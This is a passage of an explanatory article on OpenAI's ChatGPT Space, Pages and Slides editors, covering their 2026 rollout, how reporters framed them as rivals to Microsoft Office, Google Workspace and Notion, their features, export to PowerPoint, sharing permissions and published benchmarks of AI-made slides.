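# ChatGPT Pages and Slides: OpenAI's document and presentation tools and their rivalry with Microsoft Office

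## What OpenAI launched, and why it was called a rival to Office

Pages is a document editor and Slides is a presentation editor. Both run inside ChatGPT, the AI chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, as part of Space, an area where people keep files and work on them together. OpenAI announced all three on 29 September 2026 in San Francisco at DevDay, its yearly conference for software developers. Within two days, news sites in several countries were calling the tools a rival to Microsoft Office, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

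An office suite is a set of programs for documents, presentations and spreadsheets that share files, accounts and permissions. Microsoft long sold its suite of Word, PowerPoint and Excel as Microsoft Office, and now sells it by subscription as Microsoft 365, together with Outlook for email and Teams for meetings and chat. Google's equivalent, Google Workspace, includes Docs, Google Slides, Sheets, Gmail and Drive for file storage. The sharing matters as much as the programs, because a user can put a chart from the spreadsheet into the presentation, and a colleague with an account can open both.

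### The plans and the tools

Access to OpenAI's new editors depends on the user's ChatGPT plan. Go is the paid plan just above Free. Plus costs $20 a month (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Space Rolls Out to Plus Users Worldwide*). Pro, for individuals who use ChatGPT heavily, costs $100, $200 or $500 a month depending on how much use the subscriber wants. OpenAI added the $500 version on the day of the conference. Business and Enterprise are for organisations, which pay for a seat, or licence, for each user and whose administrators decide which features staff can use.

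Space replaced Library, where ChatGPT had stored users' files. It holds pages, presentations, uploaded files and folders, which users can share with other people. In the weeks before the conference, OpenAI had already connected Library to Google Drive, Box, Dropbox and Microsoft's SharePoint, and had let users share files and folders with specific people as viewers or editors (*ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). Projects, an older ChatGPT feature that groups chats, files and instructions, stayed separate.

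Pages is the document editor. A page can contain text, images, charts, tables, files and small interactive tools. Users can start one from a ChatGPT conversation, a template or scratch. Several people can edit the same page at once, each using their own ChatGPT.

Slides does the same job for presentations. A user gives ChatGPT a conversation, some files or an outline, gets a set of slides back, and then edits them by hand or asks for changes. The user can export the finished presentation as a PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides file.

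A Dot is a persistent agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision and keeps working between conversations. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own computer in the cloud. In Space, a Dot can edit a page much as a colleague would. Fewer people have access to Dots than to Pages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Dots were first available to adults on Pro and on Business Premium, the more expensive Business seat, but Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait. Enterprise customers got a trial version that was off by default.

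ChatGPT could produce office files before Space launched. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it wrote that the model could create documents, spreadsheets and presentations that follow a user's templates. But ChatGPT had no place for users to keep working on those files with other people. *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how users would usually draft something in ChatGPT, paste it into a document elsewhere, invite coworkers, collect their comments and take them back to the chatbot for another round. Space removes the need to move work between the two.

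### From September to December 2026

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Announced Space, Pages and Slides; opened Space and Pages | Pro, Business and Enterprise users, on the web and in the desktop app |
| 16 October | Began releasing Slides | Pro, Business and Enterprise users who had Space |
| 20 November | Began opening Space, with Pages and Slides, to Plus | Plus subscribers aged 18 or over, worldwide |
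| No date given | Promised Sheets, a spreadsheet editor | Nobody yet, as far as public announcements show |

OpenAI launched Pages in September but only announced Slides then, although reports often say that both launched that month. A company spokesperson told reporters that Slides was not yet available and would follow within weeks, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian article *OpenAI запускає власний офісний пакет ChatGPT* ("OpenAI launches its own ChatGPT office suite", 2026). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gave the same timing in its rundown of the conference, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

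Some of the first coverage did not distinguish the products OpenAI had released from those it had promised for later. On the day of the conference, Shipper (2026) wrote in *Vibe Check*, a hands-on review for the newsletter Every, that OpenAI was introducing apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides, without saying which were available that afternoon. A reader would reasonably have concluded that all of them were.

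Accounts differ on when in October Slides was released. Some give 20 October, the day Gangwar (2026) reported the release in *ChatGPT Slides is finally here* for Android Authority, citing a post by ChatGPT's official account on X. OpenAI's own entry is dated four days earlier. The two dates do not really conflict, because OpenAI tends to release features to a growing share of accounts over days or weeks, so the first users get a feature well before most eligible users do.

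Plus subscribers waited longest for access. Gangwar told them in October that they had no access to Slides, and that this was unsurprising because they had no access to Space either. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*, reported for Engadget on 20 November that OpenAI was extending Space to them. This release was also gradual, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Space Expands to Plus* (2026) still described it that way on 1 December, so a Plus subscriber who cannot find Space in early December may still be waiting to receive it. OpenAI has announced nothing similar for Free or Go.

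All these dates apply only partly to the phone app. Keverenge noted that at launch, phone users could find, read and share pages but not create or edit them.

Sheets does not seem to have launched. At the end of September, OpenAI described both shared presentations and shared spreadsheets as coming soon. Presentations arrived in under three weeks. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October have no entry for spreadsheets, and the reports on the opening to Plus in November mention pages, slides, images and uploaded files but no spreadsheets. ChatGPT can still create a spreadsheet file for the user, but Space has no editor in which several people can work on it. By the definition of an office suite given above, OpenAI therefore had one of the three programs in September and has had two since October.

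### A plan that leaked in 2025

The idea was at least fifteen months old by the time of the conference. In June 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had designed features for working on documents together and chatting with other people inside ChatGPT. Slashdot's *OpenAI Quietly Designed a Rival To Google Workspace, Microsoft Office* summarised the report, including its caution that OpenAI might never release the features. It also explained that the story mattered because the designs targeted the core of Microsoft's suite while Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder and its business partner.

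According to another report by The Information, summarized in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s productivity tools could step on Microsoft’s, Google’s territory*, OpenAI planned to let users create and edit presentations and spreadsheets that work with PowerPoint and Excel, without opening Microsoft's programs. ChatGPT agents would also write reports from a company's own data or from public data, and take over routine jobs such as scheduling.

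Most of this has since come true, and the main exception is the spreadsheet editor. The "rival to Office" label dates from the leak. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is reportedly building a Google Workspace and Microsoft Office rival* used it before there was a product to compare, and noted the awkward fact that Microsoft already built OpenAI's technology into Office through its own assistant, Copilot. The label was therefore already in use when OpenAI showed Space in September 2026, which is some reason to consider why reporters applied it as well as how many did.

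### Microsoft, Google or Notion

OpenAI's own descriptions were more modest than the headlines and did not say that customers should give up Word. Its release notes presented Space as a way to bring pages, files and related work together, and the only thing OpenAI said Space replaces is Library. The entry on Slides mentions PowerPoint, Keynote and Google Slides only as programs in which a user can open the finished presentation. The company described Pages as a new type of document for people and agents to work on together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the conference audience that pages and files sit together in Space as they would on a drive, but that a Space feels alive. His example was a page that a user instructs to check a team's channel and update itself with what it finds.

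The comparison with Microsoft was the reporters' inference. InternetUA, whose article appears to be a translation of one by the American site TechCrunch, made the fullest argument for it. The article argued that OpenAI was now offering workplace software, Microsoft's core business, and that Pages looked like an answer to Word and Google Docs, and the shared slides like an answer to PowerPoint. It added that Microsoft and other software companies, such as Salesforce, were also moving into AI, having spent the past year releasing their own AI products. In Turkey, CHIP Online's *ChatGPT, Microsoft Office’e rakip oluyor* (2026) put the rivalry with Microsoft Office in its headline and added Google Workspace in its summary.

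Other writers thought first of Google. Keverenge wrote that Space overlaps with Google Workspace, where the Gemini assistant can also work across documents, spreadsheets, presentations, email and stored files. On this account, OpenAI wants to set Space apart by making its agents participants in the shared workspace, whereas an ordinary assistant helps from the side. *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI's answer to Google Docs* (Barlow, 2026), published by TechRadar when Plus subscribers got access, also made the comparison with Google.

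The Russian publisher Открытые системы (Open Systems) suggested in *ChatGPT заступает на территорию офисных пакетов* (2026), or "ChatGPT steps onto the territory of office suites", that OpenAI had been aiming at a third company, Notion, which makes a program for shared notes and documents. Its reason was that pages in both OpenAI's editor and Notion consist of blocks, such as headings, paragraphs and tables, which the author can combine freely. In *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, written for Axios, Scribner (2026) also mentioned Notion, describing Space as combining pieces of Notion, Google Drive and the workplace chat program Slack.

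Shipper had used the tools before writing about them, which most of the others apparently had not. The review compared Space to Google Drive and said the document editor was meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Shipper wrote the review in Space and no longer had to switch between ChatGPT and a separate editor. Editing was also faster, because an agent has to work through a browser to edit a Google document and its changes appear very slowly, while OpenAI's own editor has no such delay. Shipper found Space in better shape than Dots, which were too buggy to recommend at the time. But "meant to replace" is a reviewer's reading of OpenAI's intentions, and one writer's review is only a limited test of a document editor.

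These comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because the writers were comparing different things. The Notion comparison concerns how a page is put together, on which Open Systems had the most concrete evidence. The Google comparison concerns how people use the tool, several at a time and mostly in a browser, giving one another access. The Microsoft comparison is mainly about who has the customers now and which partner might be annoyed. It makes the best headline, but in September it was the weakest description of the product, which had no spreadsheet editor and no presentation editor that anyone could open. The release of Slides made the comparison more accurate.

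### The figure of 1.2 billion users

Some coverage made the launch look larger than it was by mentioning OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users alongside the office tools. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" in a sentence that also describes ChatGPT as a place where people and agents can work together, which is what Space and Pages are for. But the figure is the audience that outside developers can reach with products they build to run inside ChatGPT, not the number of people who can open Space or Pages. A second Chinese article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), said that OpenAI, with its 1.2 billion weekly active users, was trying to turn its products into a complete "online office" where people would stay from morning to night.

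The 1.2 billion figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week, including people on Free and Go, who cannot create pages. On the day OpenAI published it, Plus subscribers could not create them either. The number of people with access has grown since 20 November, but access is limited to adults on Plus and users on more expensive plans. Even eligible accounts do not always have every feature. In Enterprise workspaces, for instance, sharing was at launch a preview that the organisation had to opt into. OpenAI's release notes up to the end of October give no count of the people who work in Space, so there is no figure to compare with the number who use Word or Google Docs.

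## Pages: how the document editor works

A page consists of separate blocks, which is why Open Systems compared Pages with Notion. A Word document is mostly one continuous text laid out on fixed-size sheets.

In a block editor, a user can move a table or replace a chart without disturbing the text around it. Blocks should also suit an AI system, since it can change one table and leave the rest of the document unchanged. It is unclear how far ChatGPT works this way, because OpenAI's release notes cover what users can put on a page but not how Pages stores it.

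Pages differ most from ordinary Word documents in their interactive elements. The simplest is a checklist whose items readers can tick. OpenAI has not listed the others, but they probably include things like the calculators, bill splitters and small games that ChatGPT has been able to produce in ordinary chats since October. 凤凰网 reported from the conference that people can do anything on a page that they can do in ChatGPT, including research, planning and building a small tool. Authors can also embed ready-made prompts for their readers, according to Open Systems. A colleague who opens a long report could then click a prompt to have the report's main points explained.

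### Canvas, the earlier editor

Before Pages, OpenAI released Canvas, an editor for documents and code built into ChatGPT, on 3 October 2024. Every's *OpenAI Launches a Document and Code Editor Integrated Into ChatGPT* (2024) reported that all paying subscribers got it that day.

OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* explains that a Canvas user could highlight a passage and ask a question about it or request an edit. ChatGPT could show a suggested edit beside the text with an Apply button. Shortcuts let the user change the length or reading level of a draft, or give it a final polish. Formatting was limited to bold, italics, headings and lists, so anyone who wanted a report with a proper layout had to finish it in another program.

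OpenAI seems to have moved Canvas's two functions, editing drafts and working with code, into ordinary chat. In November 2026, OpenAI's list of help articles had no entry for Canvas, but it had one on doing both tasks with "writing blocks and code blocks". These blocks seem to be parts of a chat reply, not of a page. OpenAI's release notes from mid-August to the end of October contain no announcement that Canvas was closing, and OpenAI did not present Pages as its replacement.

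### Starting a page

ChatGPT is most useful when a page starts from an existing conversation rather than a template or an empty page, because the conversation already contains the material. Someone who has spent twenty minutes discussing a plan can ask ChatGPT to turn it into a page without explaining it again.

*Ask ChatGPT for a page, not an answer*, a short video lesson from the AI tutorial site Mstimaj, shows the process on a Plus account. On 29 November, Mstimaj asked ChatGPT for a page with a packing list for a two-night trip, grouped into clothes, toiletries and documents. About seven seconds later, ChatGPT replied with a card showing the page's name, the three groups and a count of 22 items. A button on the card opened the page next to the chat. The page had a checkbox beside every item, a Share button, and a small toolbar for text, images, layout and inserting things. ChatGPT had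 also saved the page automatically in Space, under "Your items".

This test took place two months after the launch, on the cheapest plan that includes Space, so most subscribers should see similar results. It shows that the basic steps work and are quick, but a packing list is a very simple document, so the test gives little evidence of how well the editor handles a report with charts and several authors. Mstimaj also warns that on accounts that have not yet received Space, ChatGPT answers the same request with an ordinary reply.

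### Changing a page

Users can edit a page by clicking into the text and typing, or by asking ChatGPT to make the change. In Mstimaj's test, the page had a box in the bottom right corner labelled "Work with this page", where the user could describe a change in a sentence. ChatGPT can revise text, add charts or create interactive content this way.

The third way is to leave a comment. In most editors, a comment is a note to another person, who has to make the change. On a page, as Keverenge explained, a comment can also request a specific edit or hand a job to ChatGPT or a Dot. ChatGPT is enough for tasks like shortening a paragraph. A Dot suits longer jobs, such as finding the latest delivery dates and putting them in a table, partly because it can use the apps its owner has connected. The owner decides what the Dot may do on its own, and it can bring results back for review.

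OpenAI's first release of Dots excluded the Plus plan, so a Plus subscriber could get Pages in November but have no Dot to assign tasks to.

### Several people on one page

Colleagues who share a page each use their own ChatGPT. Sharing the page does not let them see one another's private chats or what ChatGPT remembers about each person.

Two people who ask for the same change may get different results, because one person's ChatGPT may have access to a file or an earlier discussion that the other's does not. Anything added to the page, even from a private source, is visible to everyone the sharing settings allow to view the page. For example, if a manager's ChatGPT copies a salary figure from a private file into a table, every reader can see it.

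OpenAI's release notes do not explain what happens when two people ask ChatGPT to rewrite the same paragraph at once. In an ordinary shared editor, conflicts are small because people usually add or delete a few words at a time, but ChatGPT can replace several paragraphs in a single edit, including one that a colleague is still typing in.

This makes the ability to reverse a change more important than usual. Google Docs and Word let users restore earlier versions of a document and suggest edits that someone else must accept. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October don't mention either feature for Pages, or undo. Pages almost certainly has undo for typing, since an editor without it would be very unusual. It is less clear whether one person can reverse a large change by a colleague's ChatGPT after other people have continued working. Until OpenAI documents this, it is sensible to copy the text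 elsewhere before asking for a big rewrite.

### Why an agent can be faster in OpenAI's own editor

The main technical argument for a new editor is speed. When an agent edits a Google document through a browser, it has to work much as a person would: it looks at the screen, finds the right place, clicks, types and checks the result before going on. These steps take time, especially when a change affects several parts of a document. A native editor lets the agent change the document directly, without moving a cursor or searching through menus.

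The evidence for this comes mainly from Shipper's test for Every. Shipper used the tools for a few days before OpenAI opened them to subscribers. Apart from the speed, Shipper liked being able to tag a Dot inside the document instead of returning to the chat to explain what it should do. Space also looked like an easy replacement for Proof, the document editor Shipper had been using, though that is a lower standard than replacing Word.

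Shipper's document was a newsletter article, which needs far less formatting than a contract or a thesis. The remark that an agent's edits in Google Docs "practically crawl in" is an impression, not a measurement. The Dot also dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often could not connect to the browser inside the app. Both Shipper and the Dot sometimes lost track of whether the Dot should be working on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate chat. Direct editing avoids the browser problems, but the Dot still can't act on a comment if it misses the message.

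Barlow, who tried Space for TechRadar in November, also liked it until having to return to the chat to make a presentation. Space therefore still required some of the switching that Shipper was glad to be rid of, although Barlow's complaint was about presentations, not pages.

The argument about speed shows that controlling a browser is slow, but not that an agent must be slow in another company's editor. OpenAI already uses other methods. On 31 August it let ChatGPT use tools that some websites provide directly to AI systems, so that the agent does not have to click through the site. On 17 September it released a ChatGPT add-in for Word, which can revise selected text and adjust headings from a sidebar. If Google offered tools of this kind for Docs, much of the difference that Shipper noticed might disappear. OpenAI could still add features to its own editor, such as comments addressed to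 a Dot, without another company's cooperation.

### A weekly report from start to finish

Suppose a project manager has to send a report every Friday. The manager has notes from a meeting, a budget spreadsheet in Google Drive and a team that needs to check the result. With Pages, the work could go like this:

1. **Collect the notes.** The manager can paste them into a chat or use the Meetings plugin, a beta feature that takes notes during a meeting and saves a summary with action items in Space. OpenAI deletes the audio once the notes are ready, so nobody can replay the meeting to settle a disagreement. The manager should read the notes the same day, while people still remember what they said.

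2. **Ask for the page.** The request might be for a weekly report with sections on progress, blockers and next steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* use the same three topics in an example of a project update. The manager then compares the draft with the notes. Typical things to look for are an item that ChatGPT left out, or a hope to finish by Friday that has become a firm deadline.

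3. **Add the figures.** ChatGPT can use the budget file through the connected Google Drive and turn it into a chart. Someone has to check the chart against the spreadsheet, including the dates and units, and make sure that ChatGPT used the current version of the file.

4. **Invite the team.** Colleagues correct their own parts and leave comments. One comment might ask ChatGPT to shorten the list of blockers, while another asks a Dot for a supplier's latest delivery date. The manager needs to know where any new information came from, and whether everyone with access to the page is allowed to see it.

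5. **Read the whole report.** By now several people and their assistants have edited the page, and its parts may contradict each other. The introduction might say that the project is on schedule while a table further down shows a two-week delay. ChatGPT may catch this if the manager asks, but it cannot know which of the two is true if neither the notes nor the files contain the answer.

Pages saves the most work in the second and third steps, where the manager would otherwise write the draft and build the chart by hand. The manager still has to do most of the checking. An Enterprise customer can automate more of the process with a team task, which is a job that recurs on a schedule. In OpenAI's example, the task posts the weekly update to an approved Slack channel. Teammates can review the results and change the instructions together. But an automatic report is easier to pass on unread, so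 the team should agree on who checks it.

### Pages and Word, feature by feature

Many people choose Word for features that simple documents, such as packing lists and newsletters, don't need. In the table below, "undocumented" means that OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October do not mention the feature for Pages. Release notes are brief, so an undocumented feature may still exist. Anyone who depends on one can check OpenAI's help article *Getting started with Space in ChatGPT* or test for the feature in Pages before moving any work.

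| Feature | In Pages | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Several people editing at once | Present | Each person uses their own ChatGPT |
| Comments | Present | A comment can also give ChatGPT or a Dot a job |
| Tracked changes | Undocumented | Canvas could show suggested edits, but that was a separate editor |
| Page layout for printing | Undocumented | The toolbar has a layout option; OpenAI does not mention margins, headers or page numbers |
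| Footnotes and bibliographies | Undocumented | ChatGPT can cite connected files in a chat |
| Long documents | Undocumented | OpenAI gives no maximum length |
| Offline use | Undocumented | Asking ChatGPT for a change needs a connection; typing might not |
| Editing on a phone | Absent at launch | Phone users could find, read and share pages |
| Importing a Word file | Undocumented | Users can upload files to Space and include files in a page |
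| Exporting to Word | Undocumented | OpenAI lists export formats for Slides but none for Pages |

Of these uncertainties, tracked changes probably matter most to businesses. When two companies negotiate a contract, their lawyers exchange drafts, and each side needs to see every word the other has changed. Shared editing alone does not provide that record. The record is even more useful with an AI editor, because ChatGPT may change a sentence that nobody asked it to touch.

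Layout and citations matter most to people who must follow formatting rules, such as those that courts, universities and publishers often set for margins, page numbers and footnotes. A tool that arranges blocks on a screen may not control where printed pages break. ChatGPT's citations let a user check which file an answer came from, but a thesis needs numbered notes and a bibliography that stay correct when the author moves a chapter.

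There is no good evidence yet on how Pages handles long documents. Mstimaj's page had 22 items and Shipper's was an article. A technical manual of several hundred pages needs a table of contents and cross-references that update automatically. It also needs an assistant that, when it changes a term in chapter two, finds the same term in chapter nine.

Using Pages for part of a job and Word for the rest depends on import and export. Colleagues can find a Word file uploaded to Space, but uploading it is not the same as converting it into blocks they can edit together. To turn a page into a Word file, a user may be able to use Work, the ChatGPT mode for longer tasks, which can create editable documents from source material or an existing template. This would produce a new document based on the page, and some things could be lost. Word has no equivalent for a prompt that a reader runs in their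 own ChatGPT, and an interactive calculator would at best become a fixed table. Someone would have to compare the file with the page before sending it to a client.

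## Slides: how the presentation editor works

Export matters more for Slides than for Pages because people often make a presentation in one program and show or edit it in another. A speaker may have to use the organiser's laptop, or a client may ask for a PowerPoint file to edit. OpenAI has also documented export better for Slides than for Pages.

Before releasing the editor, OpenAI bought NextSlide, a startup founded in mid-2025 whose product turned notes, documents and research into editable presentations (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT*). Stan reported the purchase in August, but according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Picks Up AI Presentation Creator NextSlide* (2026), it had taken place earlier in the year. NextSlide's founder, Ahmed Beshry, wrote that the team was now helping to build ChatGPT. The sentence Stan quotes does not mention Slides, but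 the editor came out about ten weeks later, so the team probably worked on it.

### From source material to a first draft

Suppose the project manager from the weekly-report example has to present the project to the company's leadership. The manager opens Work, describes the topic, audience and content, and attaches the report. ChatGPT drafts a set of slides, or deck, which opens in Space for editing. ChatGPT can also work from an existing conversation or a written outline.

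Users can also open the editor from the Create menu in Space by choosing Slide and then a blank slide or a template, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Slides* (2026), which mostly relays OpenAI's help article on the editor.

Most companies want their presentations to look alike. For a single deck, a user can attach an older one and ask ChatGPT to copy its style and layout. For a monthly deck, a template saves explaining the format each time. OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* explains how to make one with a tool called Template Creator. The user attaches a PowerPoint file or a link to a Google Slides presentation, then describes what should stay the same and what will change. The template is private to that user. To share it with colleagues, the user packages it as a plugin and asks an administrator to publish it. Templates made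 on the web do not sync with those the desktop app saves locally, so a template made in one may be missing from the other.

OpenAI's *Creating slides and docs*, a walkthrough that uses Google's file formats, shows how to turn a meeting transcript into a document before making a slide deck. ChatGPT writes the document and flags missing details. The user checks it against the transcript, and only then asks for a deck that follows the same sections. This seems like good advice for Slides as well, because a wrong date is much easier to correct in one paragraph than in a title, a chart label and a closing slide.

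OpenAI also advises that the deck should tell the story and leave out some of the detail. ChatGPT chooses what to leave out of the first draft, so if the report mentions a two-week delay in its third table, the manager should make sure Monday's deck still includes it.

### Editing by hand, by request and with other people

Users can change text, images, shapes, tables and charts directly. They can also select an element, choose "Request edits" and describe what they want, or use a prompt bar to change the whole deck. Digital Matters repeats two of OpenAI's examples, shortening a slide and updating a chart from new data.

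Many charts in business presentations have a title that states a conclusion, such as "Costs fell in October". If new figures show that costs rose, an edit that replaces only the figures will leave the title wrong. A request that covers the whole deck, such as "make this shorter", may also change slides that the team had already agreed on.

ChatGPT can generate pictures for the deck, or the user can upload them. The web version offers the fonts available to the browser, while the desktop app can use any font installed on the computer. If a company has its own typeface, two employees using the same template may therefore get different results.

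Teammates can edit a deck at the same time and leave comments if Space's sharing settings let them open it. Gangwar reported that ChatGPT can also revise the deck in response to the team's feedback, which could save the manager from making many small corrections. It will not settle disagreements, so if the head of finance wants more figures on a slide and the designer wants fewer, the manager should decide before asking ChatGPT to address the comments.

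Users can give a Dot a job by commenting on a page, but OpenAI does not mention Dots in its announcement of Slides, so it is less clear what other agents can do in a deck. As with Pages, OpenAI also does not explain in the announcement what happens when two people make conflicting edits. Digital Matters advises organisations to check that their Windows computers can run the collaborative version before staff rely on it.

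### TechRadar's complaint about going back to chat

In November, Barlow complained about having to go back to chat to make a presentation, which is odd if Space has a Create menu that includes Slide.

There are at least two possible explanations. Because the release was gradual, the option may not have reached every account. Or the menu may offer only blank slides and templates, in which case anyone who wants ChatGPT to write the first draft still has to ask for it in a conversation. The second seems more likely to me than a missing button alone would suggest,

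 because OpenAI's own instruction on the day of release was to ask ChatGPT in Work for a presentation. TechRepublic wrote in December that subscribers can build and revise presentations without leaving ChatGPT. That fits Barlow's experience, since the chat and Space are both parts of ChatGPT.

The detour hardly matters to someone who has just discussed the subject in a conversation, but it is more of a nuisance for someone who starts in Space with a folder of files open.

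Barlow complains about how a user gets to a deck, but there is much less published evidence on how good the decks are. Gangwar wrote a short launch report on the features OpenAI had announced, and Shipper's review for Every came out before anyone could open Slides.

### Why export is hard

On the web, users can export a deck to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides. The desktop app can open it in PowerPoint or Keynote, Apple's presentation program, if they are installed. Users can also present directly from ChatGPT.

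An exported file is a copy, and the live deck stays in Space. If a client corrects a price in the PowerPoint file, the deck in Space still has the old price. It makes sense to export as late as possible and agree which version counts from then on.

Exporting to PowerPoint is harder than exporting to PDF because the file has to remain editable as well as look right. A PowerPoint file is a compressed package of smaller files that describe each slide as a collection of objects, so an exporter has to translate everything in the original deck into objects that PowerPoint supports. The table lists the objects that most often matter, with a way to test each.

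| Part of the deck | What an editable file contains | How to test it in PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words in a text box, with a size and position | Click on a heading and correct a word |
| Charts | A chart object, usually with its figures in a small embedded spreadsheet | Choose Edit Data and change a number |
| Slide master | A shared design that gives slides their background, logo and fonts | Change a font in the master and see whether the slides follow |
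| Fonts | The name of each font, and sometimes the font itself | Open the file on a computer without the font and look for moved line breaks |

A missing or poorly built slide master is easy to overlook because the deck can still look perfect. But when the company changes its logo, someone has to replace it on forty slides by hand. Missing fonts cause problems sooner. If the recipient's computer lacks a font, PowerPoint substitutes another, and a heading that fitted on one line may run onto a second and cover the text below.

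Presentations have to be converted differently for Google Slides than for PowerPoint. A chart in Google Slides normally takes its figures from a Google Sheets file, while PowerPoint stores them inside the presentation. A chart can therefore look the same in both programs but be editable in only one.

An exporter can avoid nearly all of this by turning each slide into a picture. The slide then looks exactly as it did on screen, but nobody can edit its text. Other AI presentation tools let users choose. meinGPT's *Presentations (Slides)* lists one PowerPoint export with editable slides and another with images that match the screen. Cassidy also offers slides as images, along with two editable versions, one of which uses only widely available fonts for recipients who lack the company's own. Editable exports can also have faults. Genspark (2026) announced in January that it had fixed an export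 problem that made fonts inconsistent and kept some images from displaying properly.

OpenAI has not said in its release notes which method Slides uses. The export is probably editable, since the editor treats text, shapes and charts as separate objects. But in its announcement, OpenAI only lists the file formats and does not promise that the formatting will survive.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for its PowerPoint sidebar, a beta feature that *ChatGPT for PowerPoint* describes as preserving editable slide structure. This is easier for the sidebar, which works inside PowerPoint, than for Slides, which has to convert presentations on export. Digital Matters recommends checking how well a company's template survives export. Testing one typical deck with a chart and the company font should be enough to find the worst problems.

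### Tests of AI-made presentations

Researchers have tested how well AI models and experimental agents make and edit slides. These tests did not include Slides, and all the systems in the two tests below are older than it.

*AutoPresent* (Ge, Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models create new slides from descriptions. Its benchmark has 585 test cases taken from 310 decks in ten subject areas. The researchers scored each slide on its similarity to the original and, separately, on its design quality. Models that wrote code to build the slide did better than models that generated it as an image, and their slides were editable. The researchers also trained a small model for the task that came close to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is long out of date.

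Editing an existing deck differs from creating one because the model must also preserve everything it wasn't asked to change. *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with more than 800 requested changes to text, charts, tables, animations and slide masters, across 100 decks and 2,125 slides. Each case includes a finished deck showing the correct result. AI judges use images of the slides and the differences between the files to score instruction-following and appearance separately.

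The best system was the researchers' own agent, PPTPilot. It plans its edits, chooses between ready-made tools and direct changes to the code inside the PowerPoint file, then checks the result and retries if necessary. It beat the commercial systems by more than ten percentage points on the harder edits, such as those combining several changes or affecting more than one slide. The same people built the agent and the test, so the size of that lead deserves some caution. Every system, including PPTPilot, still had trouble with long tasks spanning a whole deck.

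The commercial systems in that comparison date from 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and, in the weeks around the release of Slides, added GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to Work. These newer models may well do much better, but the same kinds of mistakes are still worth checking for, especially after a request through the prompt bar, the Slides feature most like the tasks the older systems failed.

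### What Slides adds to ChatGPT's older presentation files

ChatGPT could already make downloadable PowerPoint files, and it still can. OpenAI has published an example in which ChatGPT used GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to make a seven-slide deck about OpenAI's model releases between January and mid-April 2026. It took 13 minutes and 9 seconds. ChatGPT checked previews of the slides before writing the editable file, and added a closing slide on what it had left out of the count. OpenAI chose the example, so it is probably one of the better ones.

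The older method allows revisions. In the desktop app, a user can open the file beside the conversation, mark a slide that needs a different layout and ask for a change. If the user connects Google's app, ChatGPT can also create or edit a presentation directly in Google Slides, where colleagues can work on it together.

Slides lets several people edit the same deck by hand inside ChatGPT, comment on it and ask for changes without sending files around. A team that emails a downloaded file back and forth soon has several versions and no clear final one.

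The older method has an advantage when the deck has to end up in PowerPoint, because ChatGPT writes the file in that format and nothing has to be converted from OpenAI's editor. It can also edit an existing presentation, whereas OpenAI's announcement of Slides mentions existing decks only as a guide to style. A team that wants to update last year's 60-slide sales presentation is probably better off editing the file itself, in Work or with ChatGPT's sidebar in PowerPoint. Slides is the better choice for Monday's talk to the leadership, which starts from a report and needs comments from four colleagues.

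## Space: sharing, permissions and automatic updates

A company that keeps its documents in ChatGPT has to decide who can open each one, and it needs to keep control of them when an employee leaves or a client asks for a copy. Many companies also have to keep records for years or store their data in a particular country. OpenAI has published clear rules on who can open shared work in Space, but its release notes contain much less about how long records are kept and where data is stored.

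### Who can open a shared page

To open a shared page or presentation, a person needs permission to view it and a ChatGPT account with Space, which is limited to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise. People on the Free plan cannot even read shared pages, and OpenAI does not list Go as an eligible plan. Space has no public links like those in Google Docs, which let anyone read a document without signing in.

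OpenAI set out these limits on 20 November, when it began opening Space to Plus users. The next day, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布向ChatGPT Plus用户开放Spaces协作空间，支持多人共同编辑* (2026) reported the release and, citing OpenAI's help pages, gave the same limits. They still seem to apply, since Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's notes up to 2 December, has no later entry that changes them.

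One restriction has gone since the launch: phone users can now create and edit pages too, on both iOS and Android.

OpenAI documented viewer and editor rights for Library, Space's predecessor. Enterprise users could also share a file or folder with everyone in their workspace (the organisation's ChatGPT account), and a dialog let them see, change or remove access. OpenAI introduced this sharing on 9 September, less than three weeks before Space replaced Library. Viewer and editor rights very probably carried over, since a shared editing tool would be hard to use without them, but readers can check this in a minute with a colleague's account.

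Library also had a rule that a file uploaded to someone else's shared folder belongs to the folder's owner. If the owner removes the uploader, the file stays in the folder and the uploader can no longer open it. A freelance designer who puts drafts in a client's folder could therefore lose access to them when the contract ends. Companies will mostly like this rule because they keep the work. The designer should keep copies elsewhere, at least until OpenAI documents what happens to pages in the same situation.

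### Sending a page to a client

Suppose a design agency writes a proposal in Pages and wants three people at a client to comment on it. If all three have free accounts, each would need at least Plus to read it, which would cost the client $60 a month in total.

Even on a paid plan, they may not have access to Space yet. In Business and Enterprise workspaces, sharing also depends on the organisation's settings, and OpenAI does not say in its release notes whether employees of different companies can share pages with each other. The agency's administrator or the client's may have blocked outside sharing.

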